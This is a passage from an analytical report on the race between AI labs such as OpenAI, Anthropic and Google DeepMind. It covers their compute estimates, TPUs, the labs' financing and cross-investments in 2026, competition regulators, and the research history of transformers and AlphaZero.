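The ranking of the labs by compute is therefore uncertain. If the intervals describe independent, roughly lognormal errors, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and about a 20% chance that Anthropic had more than DeepMind. It is much more certain that DeepMind had less compute than Google owned, since even the top of DeepMind's interval is only about half of Google's total.

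### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only one of these labs to have disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A simplified version of Epoch AI's method for converting electrical power to computing power has four steps.

1. *Power per chip.* A server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 inside it. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14%, which makes 1,453 watts. By the same method a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts but supplies 2.53 H100e.
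2. *Mix of chips.* Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases of capacity followed Nvidia's sales. That gives 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. Together they draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts and supply 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e.
3. *Compute per megawatt.* Dividing 4.01 H100e by 4,240 watts gives about 945 H100e per megawatt.
4. *Total.* OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts × 945 comes to about 1.8 million H100e.

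Epoch AI's median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million. Its full model includes some older, less efficient chips and draws each input from a range of values.

The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks the figure probably covered only the computing equipment. If it also covered cooling and other losses, which can raise a site's consumption by 10% to 70%, the total could be as low as 1.1 million. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10% chance. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, is 1.64 million, which makes the higher total more believable.

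### Research, inference and single training runs

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. An even split leaves about 0.9 million H100e for research at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference. If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportion as its spending, it used about 0.7 million H100e for training and research.

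The best clue to DeepMind's computing power is a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and development. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, against $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development. Epoch AI infers from this, with little confidence, that DeepMind had about 1 million H100 equivalents for research. The three leading labs may therefore have had between 700,000 and 1 million each. The computing power available to each lab matters more in the race to AGI than the amount its parent company owns, and by this measure Google's advantage nearly disappears.

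A single training run takes only a fraction of that. The largest run in Epoch AI's records produced SpaceXAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Chips run well below their rated speed during training. If they averaged a fifth of it, 200,000 H100s would need about 73 days for a run of that size, and a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would need about eight days. Most labs no longer publish such figures, so larger runs have probably taken place.

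The rest of the research compute goes mostly to experiments. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, although it had built a cluster of 100,000 for training frontier models. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A lab with twice the chips can try more ideas at once, but its next model will be better only if the researchers choose good ideas to test.

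A lab does not have to own the largest data centre to train on it. Amazon owns the largest site in Epoch AI's records, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. The site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and different companies have held the record in turn.

### What TPUs give Google

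Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom. The chips' clearest advantage is cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that a TPUv7 costs Google 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind probably pays under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half of what a lab would pay to rent Nvidia chips. For the same research budget, DeepMind could use about twice as much compute as a lab that rents.

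TPUs also give Google a supply that does not depend on how Nvidia divides its output among customers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. Google still needs outside factories and memory makers, and it buys from Nvidia, whose chips made up about a quarter of its compute at the end of 2025.

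Google's third advantage is that it can design its chips and models together. Chip designers must decide years in advance how much of a chip to devote to arithmetic, memory and links with other chips, and the best balance depends on the models it will run. Google's chip designers can ask its researchers what they plan to build, and the researchers can choose model designs that make full use of the chips. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much this helps, because Google's models differ from its rivals' in many other ways.

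Google rents and sells its TPUs to others, so the technology is not exclusive to it. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic alone wanted at least 1 million. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google started selling TPUs as hardware in 2026 but keeps most for itself. Oracle's cloud will offer them from 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026). *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) covers software that Google released in October to make TPUs easier to adopt.

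Google's rivals are also developing custom chips. In August 2026, OpenAI published the first measurements of Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom in about nine months. SemiAnalysis checked the results in its laboratory, and according to The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, Jalapeño does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell and roughly matches the newer Rubin generation on cost. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom has a contract to supply OpenAI with 1.3 gigawatts of custom chips in 2027 and expects to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028. Google has a long head start, but its rivals can now hire Broadcom, which is also Google's chip partner.

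### Why the biggest fleet has not produced the best model

Compute doesn't decide the race, since the labs with the most of it often don't have the best models. Anthropic had about two thirds as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and passed OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026. Meta's lab had nearly as much as Anthropic and has never led the index. Chip ownership matches model quality even less closely, since Microsoft and Amazon are among the four largest owners of AI chips in the world and neither has produced a leading model.

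Defenders of the premise can answer that algorithms matter too, and that a lab with better methods gets more out of each chip. OpenAI had 1.46 times as much available computing power as Anthropic. Anthropic could have made up the difference with methods 46% more efficient, or with about three months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate typical of these labs. Efficiency probably can't close a very large gap as easily. All Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100e, roughly what Meta's lab alone could use, and in computer security the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models in Epoch AI's October 2026 data. But the argument also weakens the case for the incumbents. If better methods can offset a 50% difference, Google needs a much bigger advantage in the computing power available to its lab, and it did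 not have one in 2025.

Google's problem may instead be how it allocates its chips. Kan and colleagues blame DeepMind's decline in 2026 partly on very inefficient use of its compute and on a long internal fight with Google Cloud, which they think the cloud business won. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that DeepMind's research has priority for the company's compute and that Google is "forgoing short-term revenues" to do this, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Pichai did not say how much compute research receives. Both accounts could be partly right, because research can have priority and still receive a modest share. Google said in its guidance for 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to the cloud business.

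Google cannot rent out the chips it gives to DeepMind, and the revenue it gives up by doing so is rising. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to divide their chips between research and paying customers, but those customers are paying for the lab's own models. Poor allocation of chips would explain why Google's huge fleet has not given it a lasting lead. It would also mean that the size of the fleet overstates Google's chances in the race for as long as other uses of the chips remain so profitable.

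A more hopeful explanation for Google is the delay between planning computing capacity and releasing a model that uses it. Pichai said that today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that Google plans two to three years ahead. Researchers then need months to develop a new model with the new chips. The 2024 column of the table fits this explanation fairly well, since DeepMind probably had slightly more compute than OpenAI that December and took the lead on the index the following spring. The explanation also fits Anthropic, whose compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, faster than any other lab's in the table, before it took the lead in 2026.

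But a lab may gain computing power because its models succeed, rather than the reverse. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) records that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion. Successful models brought in the money that now pays for its chips. Delay also works as an explanation only for a limited time. If DeepMind has priority access to the chips that arrived in 2026, its models should pull ahead in 2027, and if they don't, that would count heavily against the premise.

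The premise holds in a weaker form, in that a lab seems to need compute on roughly the scale of the largest few to compete at all. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since GPT-4, and they are also the three labs with the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Among these three, having somewhat more compute has not determined which one leads, and two of them rent nearly all the compute they use.

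### Capacity added in 2026

The estimates of use stop at December 2025, and all the labs have grown since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, because newer chips give more computing power per dollar. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

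Anthropic plans to have about 5 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, up from 1.4 a year earlier, and to reach 9.5 in 2027, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which draws on reporting by The Information. Even at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 865 H100e per megawatt, 5 gigawatts would be 4.3 million H100e, not far below the total Google owned at the end of 2025.

Google has also added compute. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter equal about 40% of the compute Google owned at the start of the year, though some are for Anthropic. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents by the middle of the year and had rented part of that to Anthropic, leaving about 1.1 million for its own lab.

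Contracts for later years promise even more capacity. Anthropic has signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts, 11 of them from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI aims to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 (龙玥, 2026, *IPO前的军备竞赛*). Builders still have to find sites, obtain permits and connect to the grid before that capacity is available. Several of the largest projects are late, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to fill the gap (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*).

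A shortage of computing power hurts companies that rent it more than companies that own it. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices far above those in its multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元* (2026). But companies that own chips can also run short. In June, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded Google's capacity, according to Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). Pichai said in October that a new cloud customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

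### How fast the dedicated labs' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple example from Epoch AI, their joint share starts at 20%, their compute quadruples every year and the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a factor of 4/3 a year, reaching 40% after about 2.4 years and passing 50% after 3.2 years, in early 2029.

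More recent data suggest an earlier date. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total capacity settled into growing at that rate while the two labs kept quadrupling theirs each year, their combined share would reach 40% in about a year and a half and 50% in just under two years, near the end of 2027. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made a similar forecast in August 2026, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic were on a path to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028.

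The two labs may not be able to keep quadrupling for that long. Other customers hold much of the existing capacity under long contracts, and as the labs' share rises, their growth increasingly depends on how fast the whole industry can make chips and build data centres. Epoch AI estimates that once the labs have used up the capacity available to them, growing fourfold a year would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from a level that may be near $1 trillion in 2027.

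## Who pays for the race, and who pays whom

The second premise of the case for the incumbents, that they can pay for longer, looks weaker after the 2026 accounts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, now spends more cash than its businesses bring in and sells shares and bonds to cover the difference. Anthropic's operations, meanwhile, have started to generate cash. The rivals also invest in, rent to and buy from each other so much that it is hard to say whose money funds which lab.

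### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion between July and September 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, and operating income of $40.6 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's businesses generated $42.3 billion of cash in the quarter, but the company spent $51.4 billion, or 121% of that cash, on capital expenditure, mostly data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the previous quarter.

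Profit and cash can diverge this far because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years a company uses it. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profits for the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new equipment. The rest of that spending will reduce profits in later years, whether or not the equipment brings in enough revenue to cover its cost.

Capital expenditure explains only part of the shortfall. Changes in working capital, such as unpaid bills, taxes and inventory, took $17.4 billion out of the quarter's cash flow, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had added the same amount this year, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $12 billion. Inventory alone grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion. Alphabet gives no reason for the increase, but it has begun to sell complete TPU systems, so much of the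 inventory is probably chips for other companies.

To cover the gap, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares. It has also stopped buying back its own stock, on which it had spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025. In June, it had already sold stock for $49.6 billion and arranged to sell up to $40 billion more over time (Alphabet, 2026). *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the June fundraising at $84.8 billion, which seems to include the planned sales, though Alphabet had made none of them by the end of the month.

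Alphabet's funding gap will probably widen. Gerut reports that the company plans capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its businesses generated about $180 billion of cash over the last four quarters. If that grew by 13%, the rate for the first nine months of 2026, it would reach about $203 billion. Alphabet would then need nearly $100 billion more in 2027 from lenders, shareholders or its own savings.

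Shareholders have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it published these results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Besides spending, shareholders were worried about Google Search, where revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. One fund manager whom Gerut quotes feared that AI was taking business away from search. If so, AI is slowing the growth of the income that is supposed to pay for it. An analyst wrote that Alphabet was paying for AI "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash", though he thought demand for its services was strong.

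None of this puts Alphabet in danger. It held $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, against $98 billion of long-term debt. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, with an operating margin of 36%. But the older business, Google Services, which contains Search and YouTube, no longer earns enough to cover Alphabet's capital expenditure by itself. Its operating income for the quarter was about $12 billion less than that expenditure.

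The other incumbents are spending on a similar scale. Amazon spent about $131 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, including warehouses, and early in 2026 it planned to spend about $200 billion that year. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and began 2026 planning to spend $115–135 billion. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, including leases. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and taking up most of their operating profits. Meta is the most exposed if demand for AI is weaker than expected, because it has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare chips.

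### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, lose and raise

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the value of what it owed rose with the expected share price. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, the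 first positive figure it has reported.

The table compares the third quarter at the three companies. Anthropic's figures come from Mowshowitz, who cites Bloomberg for the margin.

| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $10bn | $16.8bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 7% | Nearly 50% | 45% |
| Operating result | +$40.6bn | −$10.9bn before stock pay | About +$1.8bn before stock pay |

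Anthropic counts what cloud companies charge for its models as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even if those companies kept a third of it, Anthropic would have received about $14 billion in the quarter, well above OpenAI's total.

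Investors now treat the labs very differently too. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Further share sales brought the total to $93.5 billion. Its suppliers, including Google, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

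OpenAI has struggled to raise a much smaller sum. In October it was negotiating with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates for up to $30 billion, and had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). That month it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI had raised $15 billion by mid-November, and in early December it extended the deadline for the round, which had shrunk to $20 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). Even the full $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses at the third quarter's rate, although losses are not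 the same as cash spent and OpenAI has other money, including from a $122 billion round that closed in the spring. It has put off a stock market listing until at least 2027, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Incumbents can therefore keep paying for longer than OpenAI, but it is doubtful that they can outlast Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Adding the $119.5 billion from November gives about $250 billion before fees and later spending, roughly what Alphabet held in June. Alphabet still earns far more, but it has many other uses for the money.

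The incumbents' greater wealth would matter most in a slump, and matters much less while demand for AI keeps growing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Alphabet's quarterly report lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), which is less than two years of its revenue. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave, but Anthropic has to pay for most of its reserved capacity whether it uses it or not. If demand stopped growing for two years, Google would have to write off a bad investment, while Anthropic might not survive without new terms from its suppliers.

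### How Anthropic's rivals finance and supply it

Most of the companies Anthropic owes money to are also its competitors, its shareholders or both. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), drawing on Reuters, describes the best breakdown, which comes from a September draft of Anthropic's filing. The draft listed $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners. Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of usage for about 80% of that spending. The total has since grown to $800 billion in the public filing, so the amounts in the table are probably too low.

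| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment in the September draft | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161bn in equipment leases | Designs TPUs with Google; bought Anthropic stock in November |
| Google | $111bn | Shareholder; sells the competing Gemini models |
| Amazon | $110bn | Largest outside shareholder; sells the competing Nova models |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5bn through 2029, easier to exit | Makes the competing Grok models |
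| Microsoft | $31bn | Shareholder in both Anthropic and OpenAI |

Amazon's and Google's investments grew alongside these contracts. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It has also promised Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in its quarterly report. Alphabet pledged up to $40 billion, part of which depends on Anthropic meeting performance targets, according to the business site Catenaa. Before its listing, Anthropic projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google. At the November share price, those stakes would be worth about $220 billion and $205 billion.

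Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. Google invests cash in Anthropic, Anthropic spends much of its cash on Google's chips, and Google reports that spending as cloud revenue. The added computing capacity helps raise Anthropic's valuation, and Google then records a gain on its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet recorded $99 billion in gains on its equity holdings in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its operating income. Alphabet did not break down the total, but that spring investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and SpaceX, in which Alphabet also has a stake, went public.

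Circular payments are legitimate if someone outside the circle eventually pays. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, and most of it came from businesses that use its models. The arrangement was riskier in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had little revenue and paid for most of its compute with investors' money.

Lenders also fund the race on a large scale, as the leases tied to Broadcom show. A separate company bought TPUs from Google with about $35 billion of borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic. Google gets the sale price at once, while Anthropic pays over several years. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so Broadcom, which helped make the chips, bears most of the risk that Anthropic stops paying. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centres and power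 equipment, and would have to pay if the tenants could not.

These ties reduce the incumbents' advantage in a slump. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Google could lose rent and chip sales while its stake in Anthropic lost value. Anthropic's $111 billion commitment alone equals about a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, which is contracted revenue not yet earned. Google would still have its advertising income, but it has an interest in its rival's survival that it did not have when the race began.

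SpaceX is the most surprising company to rent out computing power, since Elon Musk founded its AI lab to compete with the others. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the lab's first large data centre, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 had computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips and that the rent for both was up to $15 billion a year, perhaps well above the market price. If that rent covered only Colossus 1, it would come to $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, but it also covers part of Colossus 2, so the true price must be somewhat lower. According to the investment firm InterCapital, either side could leave the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore take the chips back quickly if its own lab needs them, and Anthropic cannot safely plan a long project around them.

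### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is older than any of these deals and has since loosened. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, an arrangement that the $10 billion deal of January 2023 kept in place. OpenAI got access to chips it could not have afforded, but it could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build data centers.

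In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new contract before going elsewhere.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm into a company with ordinary shares and renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth about $135 billion, and a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether an expert panel had confirmed a claim of AGI. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, and in exchange OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

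Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology advances.

OpenAI's bargaining power had grown as it gained more suppliers to choose from. It signed a cloud contract with Google in 2025 and one with Amazon in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it. Amazon is now a large investor in both leading labs. Microsoft gave up control over OpenAI's supply and sales in exchange for shares, a capped income and a very large customer. Relying on that customer is risky, because OpenAI loses more than it earns and accounted for about 45% of the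 $625 billion backlog that Microsoft reported in January 2026.

### Whether to use a chip or rent it out

Google faces a sharper choice than any other incumbent between its own lab and its paying customers, because its lab might take the lead and it has customers that are already leading.

Suppose Google has a batch of chips that it can rent to Anthropic for $100 million a year. All the numbers in this example are invented, except the size of Google's stake. The chips have already arrived, so their cost is the same whether Google rents them out or keeps them. If DeepMind uses them for experiments, it earns nothing from them this year, but its chance of winning a lasting lead in AI rises by 0.1 percentage points.

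- *Rent alone.* Google should keep the chips if 0.1% of the value of a lasting lead is more than $100 million. That is true if the lead is worth over $100 billion.
- *Harm from a stronger rival.* Suppose the chips would raise Anthropic's chance by the same 0.1 points, 0.04 of them at DeepMind's expense. Renting now also costs Google 0.04% of the lead's value. The break-even value falls to $100 million / (0.001 + 0.0004), or about $71 billion.
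- *A stake in the rival.* Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so it recovers 13.7% of what Anthropic's better chance is worth. The break-even value rises to $100 million / (0.001 + 0.0004 − 0.000137), or about $79 billion.

Renting chips to Anthropic does Google no harm if Anthropic can rent the same chips from Amazon, because Anthropic becomes stronger either way. Refusing would only send the money to Amazon. This argument for renting works when chips are plentiful, but it is weak for 2027, when Google expects to have almost no cloud capacity left for new customers.

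The example also makes Kan and colleagues' complaint that Google lacks conviction more precise. A company should keep nearly every chip its lab can use well if it values a lasting lead at trillions of dollars, and rent them out if it expects AI to be an ordinary, competitive business. The choice depends just as much on how well the lab uses its chips. If DeepMind got half as much from the batch, the break-even value in the simplest case would double to $200 billion. So Google could believe firmly in AGI and still rent out its chips because it doubted that more of them would help DeepMind.

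Google has rented and sold many of its AI chips, called TPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents. They put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027, they expect Google to earn $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work in its cloud and another $120 billion from selling TPUs. These analysts think DeepMind has already lost, and their forecasts may be too high. But even at half the forecast, renting and selling chips would bring in several times Gemini's annualised revenue in mid-2026.

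Cloud profits help fund new data centres, and large orders lower the cost of developing each generation of TPU, so Google can argue that renting out chips pays for DeepMind's research. That argument holds only if Google can turn the money into more chips soon enough to help DeepMind. Factories, power and building sites currently limit how quickly Google can add capacity, so DeepMind can't easily replace a chip that Anthropic has reserved for years. The length of the contracts is therefore a bigger problem for DeepMind than their price. Kan and colleagues contrast Google with Meta and SpaceX, which they say rent out spare capacity on terms that let their own labs reclaim it.

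### Whether a stake weakens the wish to win

Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so for every $100 of profit Google takes from Anthropic, it loses $13.70 in the value of its stake. This reduces its incentive to compete with Anthropic by about a seventh, which is too little to explain why Google would fall behind. The effect does not apply when Google takes customers from OpenAI, in which it has no comparable stake.

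The supply contract could matter more, because Google may rent out fewer chips each time Anthropic loses a customer. But Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum amount, and if it spends less, according to its filing, "we must pay Google the difference". Until the contract ends, Google can therefore compete for Anthropic's customers without losing that minimum income, unless it drives Anthropic into bankruptcy.

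The stake probably matters to Google more as insurance. If Anthropic wins the race, Google will own about a seventh of the winner and may still be renting it chips. With that protection, Google's board can more easily accept a period in which DeepMind comes third. Anthropic and OpenAI lack such protection, since neither owns a large part of a competitor. But if the first company to build AGI takes most of the profits, a seventh of them would be poor compensation for coming second.

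Managers' incentives may differ from the company's. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has to increase cloud revenue, and Anthropic is one of the best customers he could have. According to Kan and colleagues, when an interviewer asked why he sold compute to a competitor of Gemini, he replied that this followed naturally from Google being a "platform company". If the stake and the contracts weaken Google's effort at all, they probably do so through internal arguments over chips, where the cloud division has signed orders and DeepMind has only the chance of a better model.

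### What competition authorities have examined

Regulators worry about the opposite problem, that the owners of chips and clouds have too much power over the labs. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand the contracts and internal documents.

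The staff found that the cloud companies received shares or a claim on revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to keep the labs from working with others. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff raised three concerns about these terms. The partnerships could make chips and skilled engineers harder for other AI developers to get. They could make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, since it would have to adapt its software to different chips. And they could give the cloud companies confidential information about a lab's technology and customers while those companies were building competing models. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

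Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and closed each case without a full investigation. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small for British merger law to apply. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. In all three cases the regulator ruled on whether it had the power to act, without finding that the partnerships were harmless to competition.

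The companies reply that the money and chips created competitors that would otherwise not exist. Anthropic told the British regulator that it was independent and could work with other partners. The record since then mostly supports them. OpenAI won the right to use other clouds, and no regulator had to order it. Anthropic now buys from at least five suppliers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, more than any of its suppliers. That share would be unlikely if the cloud companies were trying to suppress the labs they supply.

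The concern about access to chips has nevertheless grown since the regulators wrote. In 2024 a lab that disliked its supplier's terms could look for another supplier. Capacity for 2027 is now almost sold out, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft can influence the race through ordinary decisions about whose order to fill first, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell a shortage from a refusal. Labs with signed contracts have some protection, but a new lab has none and might have to compete for chips with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its possible suppliers own shares. The FTC was still looking at large technology companies' AI deals in November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

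## Research records, and why discoveries did not become a lasting lead

The third premise of the case for the incumbents is that they have the deeper research record. Google's record is deep, since its researchers invented the network design that nearly every language model now uses. But discoveries help a company win only if it can use them sooner or better than its rivals, and Google published its most useful ideas and then waited to build products on them.

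### Google and DeepMind

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight Google researchers introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time, so a chip had to finish each step before it could start the next. A transformer compares all the word fragments in a passage with one another at once. For each fragment the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update fragment i, it compares i's query with the key of every fragment j and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

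weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The network then uses those weights to average the values of all the fragments. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a trained network might give "ball" a large weight when updating "it". Chips can do these multiplications in parallel, so researchers could train much larger networks in the same time. Google used transformers mainly to improve existing products, including search from 2019.

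DeepMind worked mostly on games in those years. In March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one, after learning from human games and then from games against itself. AlphaZero (2017) needed no human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses them to look further ahead and find better moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the final result, which makes the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero passed the leading conventional program after about four hours of training on thousands of TPUs.

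AlphaZero showed that a system can improve far beyond human examples if something reliably scores its attempts. Labs now train reasoning models on the same principle in mathematics and programming. But conversation lacks the exact rules and clear winner that AlphaZero's games had. AlphaZero's search method has also been hard to apply to language models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 that it had tried a similar search and given up, partly because text can continue in far more ways than a chess game.

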